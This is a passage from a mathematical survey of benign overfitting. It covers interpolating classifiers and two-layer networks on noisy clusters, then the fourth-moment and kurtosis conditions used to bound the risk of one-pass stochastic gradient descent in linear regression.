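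The second half shows that wᵀμ is large compared with ‖w‖. Maximum-margin classifiers have no general formula, so Chatterji and Long follow gradient descent on the exponential loss. Each step adds the vectors yᵢxᵢ, weighted by their current losses. The flipped examples could keep large losses and dominate the sum. But when an example's loss is large, its own term reduces that loss quickly, with an effect proportional to ‖xᵢ‖² ≈ p. The other n − 1 examples can counteract this through inner products of size at most about ‖μ‖² + √(p log n). Their combined effect is smaller than p when p exceeds a multiple of both n‖μ‖² and n² log n, which gives the dimension condition. Under that condition, the losses stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training, so the clean majority determines the direction of w.

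These inner products are small because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, and n² appears because the proof allows for all n of them adding up instead of cancelling. Chatterji and Long suspect that the requirement can be weakened. Their simulations use n = 100 and at most 3,000 features, far below n² log n ≈ 46,000. The features are random signs, 50 of them correlated with the clean label, and 10% of the labels are flipped. When the correlation is strong enough, the test error falls as p grows beyond n, as in double descent, and then slowly rises as irrelevant features accumulate. The training error is zero throughout.

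The error bound is also loose. In the example with p = 50,000, ‖μ‖⁴/p is 0.2, so even with c = 1 the bound allows an error of 82% on top of η. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) improves the exponent by a factor of n, using an explicit formula for the classifier. If every margin constraint holds with equality, so that wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ for all i, the maximum-margin classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. This happens when each entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y has the same sign as the corresponding label. Nearly orthogonal inputs of similar length make XXᵀ close to a multiple of the identity, so the signs agree and the formula applies.

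For noise with identity covariance and no flipped labels, Cao and colleagues require p ≥ C max{n², n√(log n)‖μ‖} and ‖μ‖ ≥ C, and obtain

test error ≤ exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p)).

Without flipped labels, the fraction n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p) is the squared mean of the simple sum classifier's score on a fresh input, divided by the score's variance. The mean is n‖μ‖² and the variance is n²‖μ‖² + np. The problem is still noisy without flipped labels, because the clusters overlap and even the best classifier makes some mistakes.

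The theorem also covers a general noise covariance Σ. It requires the effective ranks from regression, r₀ and R₀, to be at least of order n^(3/2) and n², respectively, and places an upper limit on the signal. A decaying spectrum makes the problem easier. If the eigenvalues are k^(−α) for k = 1, …, p and n stays fixed, the error vanishes when ‖μ‖ grows faster than p^(1/4 − α/2) for α < 1/2, and when it grows at any rate for 1/2 < α < 1. Cao and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, up to constants, but only for Gaussian clusters; in regression, too, the upper bound extends to sub-Gaussian data more readily than the lower bound.

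### A neural network on log-concave clusters

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼᵀx),

where gradient descent trains the vectors wⱼ, and the output weights aⱼ = ±1/√m stay fixed. The activation φ is a smoothed leaky ReLU, a function that increases with slope close to 1 for positive inputs and a smaller positive slope for negative ones. The data model is the one that Chatterji and Long use, without the rotation, plus the assumption that z is strongly log-concave.

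The conditions on n, p and μ are also the same up to constants. In particular, Theorem 3.1 requires

p ≥ C max{n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)}.

It also requires a small step size and small initial weights, but the width m can be anything. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, gradient descent run for long enough fits every training label, and

test error ≤ η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)).

In the earlier example, n = 100, ‖μ‖² = 100 and p = 50,000. With all constants set to 1 and δ ignored, the dimension condition holds because p exceeds both 10,000 and about 46,000. The exponent is 100 × 10,000/50,000 = 20, so the error bound is only 4 × 10⁻⁹ above η. However, the same C appears in both the condition and the bound. If C were 10, p would have to be at least 460,000, the exponent would drop to about 0.2, and the bound would exceed 1. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales but doesn't predict the error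 at this sample size.

The scaling is the best possible for Gaussian clusters. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett cite Giraud and Verzelen's result that no method can have an error below η + c exp(−c′n‖μ‖⁴/p) in this regime when the flips are random.

The proof extends the loss-ratio argument used for linear classifiers. It also gains the factor of n in the exponent by bounding the length of each gradient step more tightly. Chatterji and Long bound the length of a sum of n vectors by the sum of their lengths. When the vectors are nearly orthogonal and have similar weights, the true length is smaller by a factor of about √n, which becomes n when squared.

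### Why the proof uses strong log-concavity

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a linear score, but a network's output is a nonlinear function of z. The slope of this function is at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of the matrix with rows wⱼ. Under strong log-concavity, Lipschitz functions of z concentrate around their means, so the proof requires only the network's average margin on clean data and the size of its weights. In the example with constants set to 1, the average margin is √20 ≈ 4.5 times the size of the weights.

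For random signs, those two numbers don't determine the error of a general function. The earlier counterexample to Lipschitz concentration shows this. It is the distance to the nearest sign vector whose entries sum to zero or less. At p = 50,000 its mean is about 8.7, although it is zero for about half of all sign vectors. Subtracting 4.2 gives a score with slope 1 and mean 4.5 that is negative on about half of the inputs. With a Gaussian z, any function with slope 1 and mean 4.5 is negative with probability at most 2 exp(−4.5²/2), or about 0.01%.

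This score isn't a two-layer network with weights of the same size, though, and for such networks a cruder argument is enough. Because φ has slope at most 1, moving from the cluster centre to the input changes the output by at most

Σⱼ |aⱼ| |wⱼᵀz|.

Each wⱼᵀz is sub-Gaussian with scale proportional to ‖wⱼ‖. Sub-Gaussian scales obey the triangle inequality, so the sum's scale is at most a constant times Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most a constant times ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of squared weights. The output therefore has Gaussian-type tails around its mean for any sub-Gaussian z, including random signs.

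The bound is weaker than Lipschitz concentration, because ‖W‖_F can be up to √m times ‖W‖. But Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett replace ‖W‖ with ‖W‖_F at the end of this step anyway, and they also state their lower bound on the average margin relative to ‖W‖_F. They assume strong log-concavity only to obtain concentration, so their theorem probably also holds for sub-Gaussian clusters. Strong log-concavity would matter more for deeper networks or for bounds that depend on ‖W‖.

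*Benign Overfitting of Non-Smooth Neural Networks Beyond Lazy Training* (Xu and Gu, 2023) weakened the assumption in a different way and extended the theorem to activations with a kink, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU. The noise only needs a bounded logarithmic Sobolev constant, according to *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024). The corresponding inequality uses a function's average squared gradient to bound how much the function varies. It implies Lipschitz concentration and holds for some densities that are not log-concave. Random signs violate it because a smooth function can take different values at −1 and 1 and still have zero gradient at both.

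### Sub-Gaussian clusters through the margin conditions

Frei, Vardi and colleagues avoid nonlinear concentration by showing that the trained network has a linear decision boundary. They use an exact leaky ReLU, φ(q) = max(ℓq, q) with 0 < ℓ < 1, so scaling the network's weights scales its output by the same factor. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Earlier work showed that, once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow on networks with this scaling property converges in direction to a network that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for maximum margin. These are the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A network can satisfy them without having the largest possible margin.

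When the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, any such network predicts the same sign as a linear classifier

w = Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where the coefficients sᵢ are positive and the largest is at most about 1/ℓ² times the smallest. This is a reweighted version of the simple sum classifier. Its score on a fresh input is linear, so sub-Gaussian tails are sufficient and Hoeffding's inequality applies again.

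For k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres μ₁, …, μₖ, the resulting bound is

test error ≤ η + exp(−n minⱼ‖μⱼ‖⁴/(Ck²p)).

The theorem doesn't directly cover two opposite clusters, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues note that a small change to the proof does.

Besides its different tail assumption, the result describes the limit of gradient flow, whereas the earlier theorem holds after a finite number of gradient steps. It also assumes that labels flip independently at random, while the earlier theorem lets an adversary choose the flips. In return, the result gives an explicit limit on the noise rate, η ≤ 0.49ℓ². This is about 12% for ℓ = 1/2 but only 0.5% for ℓ = 0.1, whereas the maximum-margin linear classifier tolerates up to 49%.

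The near-orthogonality requirement is also more explicit. For inputs of equal length, the squared length must be at least 3n/ℓ³ times the largest inner product between two inputs. For Gaussian clusters with n = 100, ‖μ‖² = 100 and ℓ = 1/2, a typical sample satisfies this only when p is above roughly 80 million. By then n‖μ‖⁴/p is about 0.01, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless the clusters are much further apart.

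The same argument covers inputs that don't form clusters. In a second theorem, x has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, and the clean label is the sign of the first coordinate. That coordinate must have much more variance than the others and not too much probability near zero. For example, if x is Gaussian with variance p^ρ in the first coordinate and 1 in the rest, overfitting is benign for 1/2 < ρ < 1 when p is at least n^(1/(1−ρ)), up to logarithms. The error above η decays only like p^(1/2 − ρ), because inputs near the decision boundary are hard to classify even when w is nearly correct.

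### Heavier tails

Sub-Gaussian tails may be too light to describe features in real networks. In *Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs*, Okudo and Kobayashi (2024) estimated the tails of features inside convolutional networks trained on four image datasets and found many components with heavier tails than a Gaussian. They also extended the linear theorem to noise coordinates that exceed t in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−t^α/K), for a fixed α between 0 and 2. Sub-Gaussian coordinates have α = 2 and exponential ones have α = 1.

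The theorem now requires

- p ≥ C max{n‖μ‖², n²(log(n/δ))^(2/α)},
- ‖μ‖ ≥ C(log(n/δ))^(1/α),

and gives

test error ≤ η + exp(−c(‖μ‖⁴/p)^(α/2)).

The table shows these quantities with constants set to 1, for n = 100 and δ = 0.01. The last column uses ‖μ‖⁴/p = 100.

| α | Smallest p from the n² term | Smallest ‖μ‖ | Bound on the error above η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92,000 | 3.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 | 850,000 | 9.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
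| 1/2 | 72 million | 85 | 0.04 |

The dimension condition keeps the same powers of n but has a larger exponent on the logarithm. At practical sample sizes, that logarithm can matter more than the powers of n. The gradient step size allowed by the theorem also shrinks as the tails get heavier. When n and p grow together, a step size of order p^(−2/α) is sufficient, compared with 1/p for sub-Gaussian inputs.

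The error bound is probably too pessimistic, because it is derived as if wᵀz had tails as heavy as those of a single coordinate. When the weight in w is spread over many coordinates, wᵀz is close to Gaussian except far out in the tails. In Okudo and Kobayashi's simulations with 200 training examples, the test error settles near the 5% noise rate as p increases to 1,500, even for α = 1/4.

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) requires only moment conditions on the noise. The noise is z = gΣ^(1/2)ξ, where the coordinates of ξ are independent with a bounded moment of some order r, 2 < r ≤ 4, and g is an independent random factor that scales the vector's length. This includes elliptical noise. The proof requires the noise vectors to be nearly orthogonal, but doesn't require them to have similar lengths.

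Fewer moments make near-orthogonality harder to guarantee. With identity covariance and bounded g, the condition on p is of order n³ for r = 4 and n^(11/3) for r = 3. The bound on the test error is also polynomial instead of exponential, because Chebyshev's inequality replaces Hoeffding's. For g = 1 it is

η + (c/(1 − 2η)²)(ηn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

With n = 100, p = 1 million and ‖μ‖² = 1,000, the terms in the second bracket add up to about 0.011, and the sub-Gaussian exponent n‖μ‖⁴/p is 100. Overfitting is still benign under the weaker assumption when ‖μ‖ grows faster than (p/n)^(1/4), but the guaranteed rate is far slower.

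The term ηn/p doesn't depend on μ, so with flipped labels the bound stops improving once ‖μ‖² is much larger than p/n. This happens because, to fit a flipped label, w needs a component along zᵢ of length at least wᵀμ/√p to outweigh wᵀμ. It needs such a component in about ηn nearly orthogonal directions, so ‖w‖² is at least about (ηn/p)(wᵀμ)², however far apart the clusters are. Hashimoto and colleagues confirm this with lower bounds, for Gaussian ξ and for noise whose direction is close to uniform.

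The length factor g also affects classification differently from regression. In regression with elliptical inputs, the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator is proportional to E[1/τ], or E[1/g²] in this notation, so short inputs always increase the variance. In the classification bound, E[1/g²] multiplies the term ηn/p but divides the term p/(n‖μ‖⁴). Without flipped labels, unusually short noise vectors therefore improve the bound, because those training inputs lie closer to their cluster centres and the classifier gives them more weight.

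### Without nearly orthogonal inputs

Karhadkar and colleagues reduce the dimension required for a network from order n² log n to order n. They train a leaky ReLU network with the hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1, so training stops after finitely many steps. They bound the size of the trained weights, relative to the network's width, by a constant times the size of the maximum-margin linear classifier's weights, instead of tracking individual losses. This bound holds for any linearly separable data.

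However, the noise must again be Gaussian, it must be orthogonal to μ, and the signal must be stronger. In the scaling used above, overfitting is benign when ‖μ‖² is at least of order p/k, where k is the number of flipped training labels. When ‖μ‖² is below a small constant, the test error is at least 1/8. The theorems don't cover values between these two levels. In the running example with five flipped labels, p/k is 10,000, so ‖μ‖² = 100 is in this uncovered range.

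*Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent in leaky ReLU two-layer Neural Networks* (Hashimoto, 2025) drops the near-orthogonality assumption without returning to Gaussian data. The key step is proving that the weights of a leaky ReLU network converge in direction under ordinary gradient descent with the exponential loss, which earlier work had shown only for gradient flow. Hashimoto then derives conditions for benign overfitting from the limiting direction and shows that sub-Gaussian mixtures satisfy them with high probability. Benign overfitting in this type of network therefore does not require strong log-concavity.

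In a fixed dimension, near-orthogonality is impossible once n is large, because only p vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, nevertheless prove that ReLU networks can overfit benignly there. Some neurons are initially active only on small caps of the sphere, and these caps shrink as n grows. After training, the network combines a smooth ridge-regression fit with narrow spikes that absorb the remaining training errors, as spare dimensions do in the other theorems. However, the proof assumes that the inputs are uniform on the sphere.

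## The fourth-moment condition and which data satisfy it

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) never inverts the Gram matrix, so proofs about it can replace the assumption of sub-Gaussian tails with an inequality on the input's fourth moments. This inequality has a single constant, α, which is 3 for Gaussian inputs.

### From one step of SGD to the condition

An SGD step with step size η uses a fresh sample (x, y) to change the coefficients from w to w + η(y − xᵀw)x. Without label noise, this multiplies the error w − β by I − ηxxᵀ, as noted earlier. If B is the mean of (w − β)(w − β)ᵀ before the step, the mean after it is

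B − η(ΣB + BΣ) + η² E[(xᵀBx) xxᵀ].

The covariance of x determines everything here except the last expectation, which is the fourth-moment operator

M(A) = E[(xᵀAx) xxᵀ]

applied to A = B. Gradient descent on the expected loss, which uses no individual samples, would have ΣBΣ in its place. The difference M(B) − ΣBΣ equals E[(xxᵀ − Σ)B(xxᵀ − Σ)]. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so sampling can only add to the error.

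Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, assume that for some constant α

M(A) ≼ α tr(ΣA) Σ

for every positive-semidefinite A. The symbol ≼ means that vᵀM(A)v is at most α tr(ΣA) vᵀΣv for every vector v. When A = B, the factor tr(ΣB) is the expected excess risk of the current coefficients. The condition therefore limits the error that sampling adds in any direction to a multiple of the current risk times the input's variance in that direction.

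Earlier work on SGD assumed less. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, required only that

E[‖x‖² xxᵀ] ≼ R²Σ

for some constant R². The left side is M(I), so setting A = I in the fourth-moment condition gives this bound with R² = α tr(Σ).

The choice A = I is enough to control the total squared error, tr(B). The trace of M(B) is E[(xᵀBx)‖x‖²] = tr(B M(I)), which is at most R² tr(ΣB), so one noiseless step reduces tr(B) by at least η(2 − ηR²) tr(ΣB). But the excess risk depends on which directions the error lies in, which tr(B) does not measure. Zou and colleagues find that the R² condition is enough for the part of the risk that comes from label noise, but they use the stronger condition for the part that comes from the starting point.

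The R² condition holds for any input with ‖x‖² ≤ R², whatever its distribution. *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger Convergence Rates for Least-Squares Regression* (Dieuleveut, Flammarion and Bach, 2016) shows that R² must be at least tr(Σ). Taking the trace of both sides of the condition gives E‖x‖⁴ ≤ R² E‖x‖², and E‖x‖⁴ is at least (E‖x‖²)² = tr(Σ)². The weaker condition is still used, for example in *Unbiased least squares regression via averaged stochastic gradient descent* (2024).

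### The condition as a bound on kurtosis

The fourth-moment condition looks like a statement about matrices, but it is equivalent to a bound on the kurtosis of every one-dimensional projection:

E[(vᵀx)⁴] ≤ α (vᵀΣv)² for every v.

To get from the kurtosis bound to the condition, take A = uuᵀ first. For any v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

vᵀM(uuᵀ)v = E[(uᵀx)²(vᵀx)²] ≤ √(E[(uᵀx)⁴] E[(vᵀx)⁴]) ≤ α (uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv).

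Since uᵀΣu = tr(Σuuᵀ), this is the condition for A = uuᵀ. Every positive-semidefinite A is a sum of such matrices with non-negative weights, and both sides of the condition are linear in A, so the condition holds for every A. Conversely, setting A = vvᵀ in the condition and multiplying by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives the kurtosis bound with the same α.

The smallest possible α is therefore the largest kurtosis of any projection. Dieuleveut and colleagues had already used the Cauchy–Schwarz step to show that bounded kurtosis implies

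E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀDx)] ≤ α tr(ΣA) tr(ΣD)

for all positive-semidefinite A and D. This is the fourth-moment condition in another form, five years before Zou and colleagues stated it. The kurtosis bound itself is older still. *Stochastic Composite Least-Squares Regression with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2017) describes it as common in the analysis of least-mean-square algorithms, the signal-processing name for SGD with squared loss.

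Bach and Moulines estimated the largest kurtosis on real datasets. For three dense datasets they used FastICA, an algorithm that searches for projections with extreme kurtosis. Their estimates were 6 for *alpha*, about 580 for *quantum* and about 960 for *covertype*, so real data can be far from the Gaussian value of 3. For three sparse datasets they looked only at individual features and found values between 13,000 and 20,000.

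The kurtosis estimates for the sparse datasets are weak evidence about the underlying distributions. With n samples, the empirical kurtosis of a projection is at most n, and a feature that is nonzero in just one sample reaches that limit. The three sparse datasets have 12,678, 20,242 and 19,996 samples, and the estimates match these numbers to the reported precision.

The same problem affects every dataset with p ≥ n and linearly independent inputs. Some direction v is then orthogonal to all the training inputs except one, and the empirical kurtosis in that direction is exactly n. This happens even with Gaussian inputs, whose true α is 3. So in the overparameterised regime we can't estimate α by maximising the empirical kurtosis over directions, and we have to bound it using assumptions about the distribution.

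### Values of α

For Gaussian inputs, the pairing rule for fourth moments gives

M(A) = 2ΣAΣ + tr(ΣA)Σ.

Since ΣAΣ ≼ tr(ΣA)Σ, α = 3 is sufficient. It is also necessary, because every Gaussian projection has kurtosis 3.

Multiplying x by an invertible matrix only relabels the directions, so α depends on the whitened input z and not on Σ. If z is uniform on the sphere of radius √p, its projections onto unit vectors all have the same distribution, and α is their kurtosis, 3p/(p + 2).

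Every p-dimensional distribution with an invertible covariance has an α of at least 3p/(p + 2). Averaging E[(vᵀz)⁴] over all unit vectors v gives 3E‖z‖⁴/(p(p + 2)), and E‖z‖⁴ is at least p², so the average kurtosis is at least 3p/(p + 2). Since α is the largest kurtosis, it can't be below this average. Zou and colleagues note that α is always at least 1, but in high dimension it can't be much below 3, the Gaussian value.

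If z has independent coordinates with kurtosis κ, then for a unit vector v

E[(vᵀz)⁴] = 3 + (κ − 3)(v₁⁴ + … + vₚ⁴).

The sum of fourth powers lies between 1/p and 1, so α = max(3, κ) is sufficient. When κ > 3, the worst direction is a single coordinate axis. For random signs, κ = 1 and the worst direction weights all coordinates equally, which gives α = 3 − 2/p.

For elliptical inputs x = √τ g, the shared factor τ multiplies the fourth moments by E[τ²] and the covariance by E[τ], so

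α = 3E[τ²]/(E[τ])².

For a multivariate t distribution with ν > 4 degrees of freedom, α is 3(ν − 2)/(ν − 4), which equals 9 for ν = 5. If ν ≤ 4, the fourth moment is infinite and no finite α satisfies the condition. When τ is uniform between 0 and 2, the interpolator's expected risk is infinite, but α is only 4.

The calculation for elliptical data also applies to mixtures of mean-zero Gaussians. If every component has covariance at most CΣ, then α is at most 3C.

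Lemma A.1 of Zou and colleagues covers sub-Gaussian inputs. If every projection of z on a unit vector exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2s²)), integrating this tail bound gives a fourth moment of at most 16s⁴, so α = 16s⁴ is sufficient. For Gaussian inputs and random signs, with s = 1, the bound is 16, more than five times the true values.

The table compares the smallest α with the smallest R² for several inputs with identity covariance. Inputs marked "independent" have independent, standardised coordinates.

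| Input | Smallest α | Smallest R²/tr(Σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 1 + 2/p |
| Uniform on the sphere | 3p/(p + 2) | 1 |
| Independent random signs | 3 − 2/p | 1 |
| Independent Laplace | 6 | 1 + 5/p |
| Independent Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 1 + 8/p |
| Independent Weibull, shape 0.5 | 87.7 | 1 + 86.7/p |
| Multivariate t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 3 + 6/p |

Heavy-tailed independent coordinates raise α but hardly affect R² in high dimension, because the squared length of the input averages over many coordinates. In the multivariate t distribution, all coordinates share a random length factor, which doesn't average out. In high dimension, R² is therefore about three times as large for the multivariate t as for independent t coordinates, although α is the same for both.

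The limit on the step size η depends on which fourth-moment condition is used. Bach and Moulines allow any η below 1/R², while Zou and colleagues require η < 1/(α tr(Σ)). With 1,000 independent t-distributed coordinates, the second limit is about one-ninth of the first.

### One-hot inputs

The condition excludes some simple and common inputs. A one-hot input equals the coordinate vector eᵢ with probability qᵢ, and so records which of p categories a sample belongs to. Its second-moment matrix, which takes the place of Σ, is diagonal with entries qᵢ. (Giving each input a random sign would make its mean zero without changing Σ or M.) The fourth-moment operator keeps only the diagonal of A:

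M(A) = diag(q₁A₁₁, …, qₚAₚₚ).

Setting A = eᵢeᵢᵀ in the condition gives qᵢ ≤ αqᵢ², so α must be at least 1/qᵢ for every category. The smallest α that works is 1/q_min, where q_min is the smallest probability. This is at least p, and with infinitely many categories no finite α works. But every one-hot input has length 1, so R² = 1 = tr(Σ), the smallest value R² can have.

*Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent For Least Squares Regression* (Jain, Kakade and colleagues, 2017) had already used one-hot inputs as a hard case. It defines the statistical condition number as the smallest κ̃ for which M(Σ⁻¹) ≼ κ̃Σ. This number governs how many samples the sample covariance needs to approximate Σ in every direction. It is p + 2 for Gaussian inputs, whatever the eigenvalues of Σ, and 1/q_min for one-hot inputs. With fewer than about 1/q_min samples, the rarest category may not have appeared, in which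 case no method can learn its coefficient.

The simulations compare Gaussian and one-hot inputs in 50 dimensions, with an ordinary condition number of about 100,000. An accelerated version of SGD is much faster than plain SGD on the Gaussian inputs, where κ̃ is 52, but performs about the same on the one-hot inputs, where κ̃ is about 100,000.

Zou and colleagues conjecture that their own proof can be modified to use a weaker condition,

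M(A) ≼ a tr(ΣA)Σ + b‖Σ‖ Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2)

for every positive-semidefinite A, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue. They state that one-hot inputs satisfy it with a = 0 and b = 1. A direct calculation shows that these constants are wrong. For a diagonal A, the i-th diagonal entry is qᵢAᵢᵢ on the left and b q_max qᵢAᵢᵢ on the right, where q_max is the largest probability. So b must be at least 1/q_max, which is above 1 whenever there is more than one category. With b = 1/q_max, the two sides are equal for every diagonal A.

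For other matrices A, no choice of b is enough. Suppose two categories have the same probability q. Let v = e₁ + e₂, u = e₁ − e₂ and A = vvᵀ. Then uᵀM(A)u = 2q, but the term with b contributes nothing because uᵀΣ^(1/2)v = 0. The remaining term is 4aq², so a must be at least 1/(2q). If all categories are equally likely, the proposed condition therefore improves on the original α by at most a factor of two.

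We can repair the conjecture by restricting A. Zou and colleagues say in a footnote to the original condition that their proof can be adapted to require the condition only for matrices A that commute with Σ, and that the lower-bound condition described below relaxes in the same way. This is because the risk involves M(B) only through traces tr(D M(B)), where D is a function of Σ. Such a trace equals tr(B M(D)), so a bound on M(D) is enough.

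If the probabilities qᵢ are all different, every A that commutes with Σ is diagonal, so one-hot inputs satisfy the weaker condition with a = 0 and b = 1/q_max. If some probabilities are equal, non-diagonal matrices also commute with Σ, including the one in the example above, so the condition must be restricted to diagonal A instead.

Restricting A does not help one-hot inputs satisfy the original condition, since eᵢeᵢᵀ is diagonal, but it can make a large difference for other inputs. For example, the trigonometric features √2 cos(jt) and √2 sin(jt) described earlier can be rescaled so that each frequency j has its own eigenvalue in Σ. The squared projection on any eigenvector is then at most twice its mean, so α = 2 is sufficient for all A that commute with Σ. For general A, α must grow in proportion to p, because the projection that sums all the cosines with equal weight after whitening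 has a sharp peak at t = 0 and a kurtosis of about 2p/3.

One-hot inputs are also simple enough to analyse without α or any general condition. Without label noise, a step changes the error in coefficient i only when category i appears, and then multiplies it by 1 − η. Each step therefore multiplies the mean squared error of that coefficient by 1 − qᵢ + qᵢ(1 − η)², independently of the other coefficients. The coefficient of a rare category converges slowly, but its error contributes little to the risk.

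*The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives separate risk bounds for one-hot inputs and uses them to compare SGD with ridge regression. Whenever ridge regression's excess risk on a one-hot problem is below the noise variance, SGD with a tuned step size and the same number of samples matches that risk up to a constant factor. On some one-hot problems, ridge regression needs nearly the square of SGD's sample size, or about 1.2 million samples when SGD has 10,000, ignoring constants.

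For Gaussian inputs, the general guarantee is weaker. SGD may need more samples than ridge regression, by a factor that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and the spectrum of Σ. So a large α doesn't imply that SGD performs badly.

### The companion lower bound

To prove that their risk bound is sharp, Zou and colleagues also assume that sampling adds a minimum amount of error:

M(A) − ΣAΣ ≽ β tr(ΣA)Σ

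for every positive-semidefinite A. Here β is a non-negative number, not the coefficient vector. Taking A = uuᵀ and multiplying by vᵀ and v turns the condition into

Var((uᵀx)(vᵀx)) ≥ β (uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv).

So the product of any two projections must vary by at least a fixed amount relative to their sizes. As with α, checking matrices of the form uuᵀ is enough.

Zou and colleagues state that β = 2 for Gaussian inputs. This is true only in one dimension. The Gaussian formula for M gives

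M(A) − ΣAΣ = ΣAΣ + tr(ΣA)Σ,

and for p > 1 the term ΣAΣ can vanish in some directions. If uᵀΣv = 0, for example, the two projections are independent, and the variance of their product is exactly (uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv). The largest valid β is therefore 1, the value that Zhao, Li and Gu (2026), in *Settling the Burn-in Gap*, give. The correction halves one term of the lower bound on the risk and leaves its order unchanged.

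For other inputs β can be much smaller. If z has at least two independent coordinates with kurtosis κ, the largest valid β is min(1, (κ − 1)/2). This is 1 for Laplace or Student t coordinates, 0.4 for uniform ones, and 0 for random signs, because the square of a sign is always 1 and has no variance. β is also 0 for one-hot inputs with two or more categories, because the product of two different coordinates is always zero. A uniform distribution on the sphere has β = p/(p + 2) for p ≥ 2, which is close to the Gaussian value when p is large, and a multivariate t with 5 degrees of freedom has β = 3. Heavy tails can therefore strengthen the lower bound, and inputs such as random signs or one-hot vectors can remove part of it.

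The constants α and β only give upper and lower bounds on the error after each step, and small differences can accumulate over many steps. Zhao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with two inputs of variance 1. One is Gaussian, with fourth moment 3. The other is 0 with probability 1/2 and √2 or −√2 with probability 1/4 each, so its fourth moment is 2. Both satisfy the two conditions with α = 3 and β = 1.

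Without label noise, each SGD step multiplies the mean squared error by 1 − 2η + 3η² for the Gaussian input and by 1 − 2η + 2η² for the other. At η = 0.1 these factors are 0.83 and 0.82. After 1,000 steps both errors are tiny, but the Gaussian error is about 180,000 times the other. No formula that uses only Σ, α, β, the noise level, the starting error and the algorithm's settings can match both errors.

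## Risk of stochastic gradient descent under the fourth-moment condition

One-pass SGD uses each sample for a single update, so its expected risk depends on the input distribution only through second and fourth moments. Zou and colleagues used this to bound the risk under the fourth-moment condition, in any dimension and for any covariance with a finite trace.

### Why four moments are enough

Let w* be the true coefficient vector. SGD starts from w₀, takes steps of fixed size η, and returns w̄, the average of w₀, …, wₙ₋₁.

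The error w − w* is the sum of two parts. One starts at w₀ − w* and evolves as if the labels had no noise. The other starts at zero and gains ηεx at every step. Let Bₜ and Cₜ be the second-moment matrices of these two parts after t steps, and let

T(A) = A − η(ΣA + AΣ) + η²M(A),

where M is the fourth-moment operator. If the label noise is independent of the input, then

- Bₜ = T(Bₜ₋₁),
- Cₜ = T(Cₜ₋₁) + η²σ²Σ, with C₀ = 0.

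These recursions are exact because each new input is independent of the coefficients it updates. If SGD used a sample twice, the current error would already depend on that sample, and the recursions would no longer hold.

The risk of w̄ also depends on correlations between iterates, but these involve no additional moments of the inputs. Given the coefficients at one step, the expected error k steps later is (I − ηΣ)ᵏ times the error at that step. So two input distributions with the same second and fourth moments give exactly the same expected risk at every n, even if their higher moments differ.

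In the earlier example, each input is zero with probability 1/2, so the Gram matrix is almost always singular. In SGD, a zero input leaves the coefficients unchanged. If the other inputs are Gaussian, the fourth-moment condition holds with α = 6 instead of 3, and the bounds below apply.

### Bounding the label noise

The matrix Cₜ starts at zero and grows with t. The proof bounds it twice, and both bounds need only the weaker condition M(I) ≼ R²Σ. The crude bound is

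Cₜ ≼ cI, with c = ησ²/(1 − ηR²).

A short induction gives this. The map T preserves the order ≼, so if Cₜ₋₁ ≼ cI, then

Cₜ ≼ T(cI) + η²σ²Σ ≼ cI − η(2c − ηR²c − ησ²)Σ.

For this value of c the bracket equals c, which is positive, so Cₜ ≼ cI as well.

In high dimensions the crude bound is too loose. After averaging, it allows each weak direction to add on the order of σ²ηλᵢ to the risk, so together they can add σ²η times their total variance, which needn't shrink as n grows.

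Zou and colleagues therefore apply the crude bound only inside M. Since M(Cₜ₋₁) ≼ cR²Σ, the recursion becomes

Cₜ ≼ (I − ηΣ)Cₜ₋₁(I − ηΣ) + (η²σ²/(1 − ηR²))Σ.

The fourth moments have now disappeared, and each eigenvector of Σ can be treated separately. The noise variance in direction i is at most c(1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ), so a weak direction accumulates noise slowly. After averaging, direction i adds at most a constant times

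(σ²/n) min{1, (ηnλᵢ)²}

to the risk. A direction with λᵢ ≥ 1/(ηn) costs about as much as one fitted coefficient in ordinary least squares. Weaker directions cost less, and the cost falls with the square of the eigenvalue.

### Bounding the effect of the starting point

The same method doesn't work directly for Bₜ, which shrinks as SGD forgets its starting point. A bound that holds at every step would have to be as large as B₀. The proof instead follows the running sum Sₜ = B₀ + … + Bₜ₋₁, which does grow and satisfies

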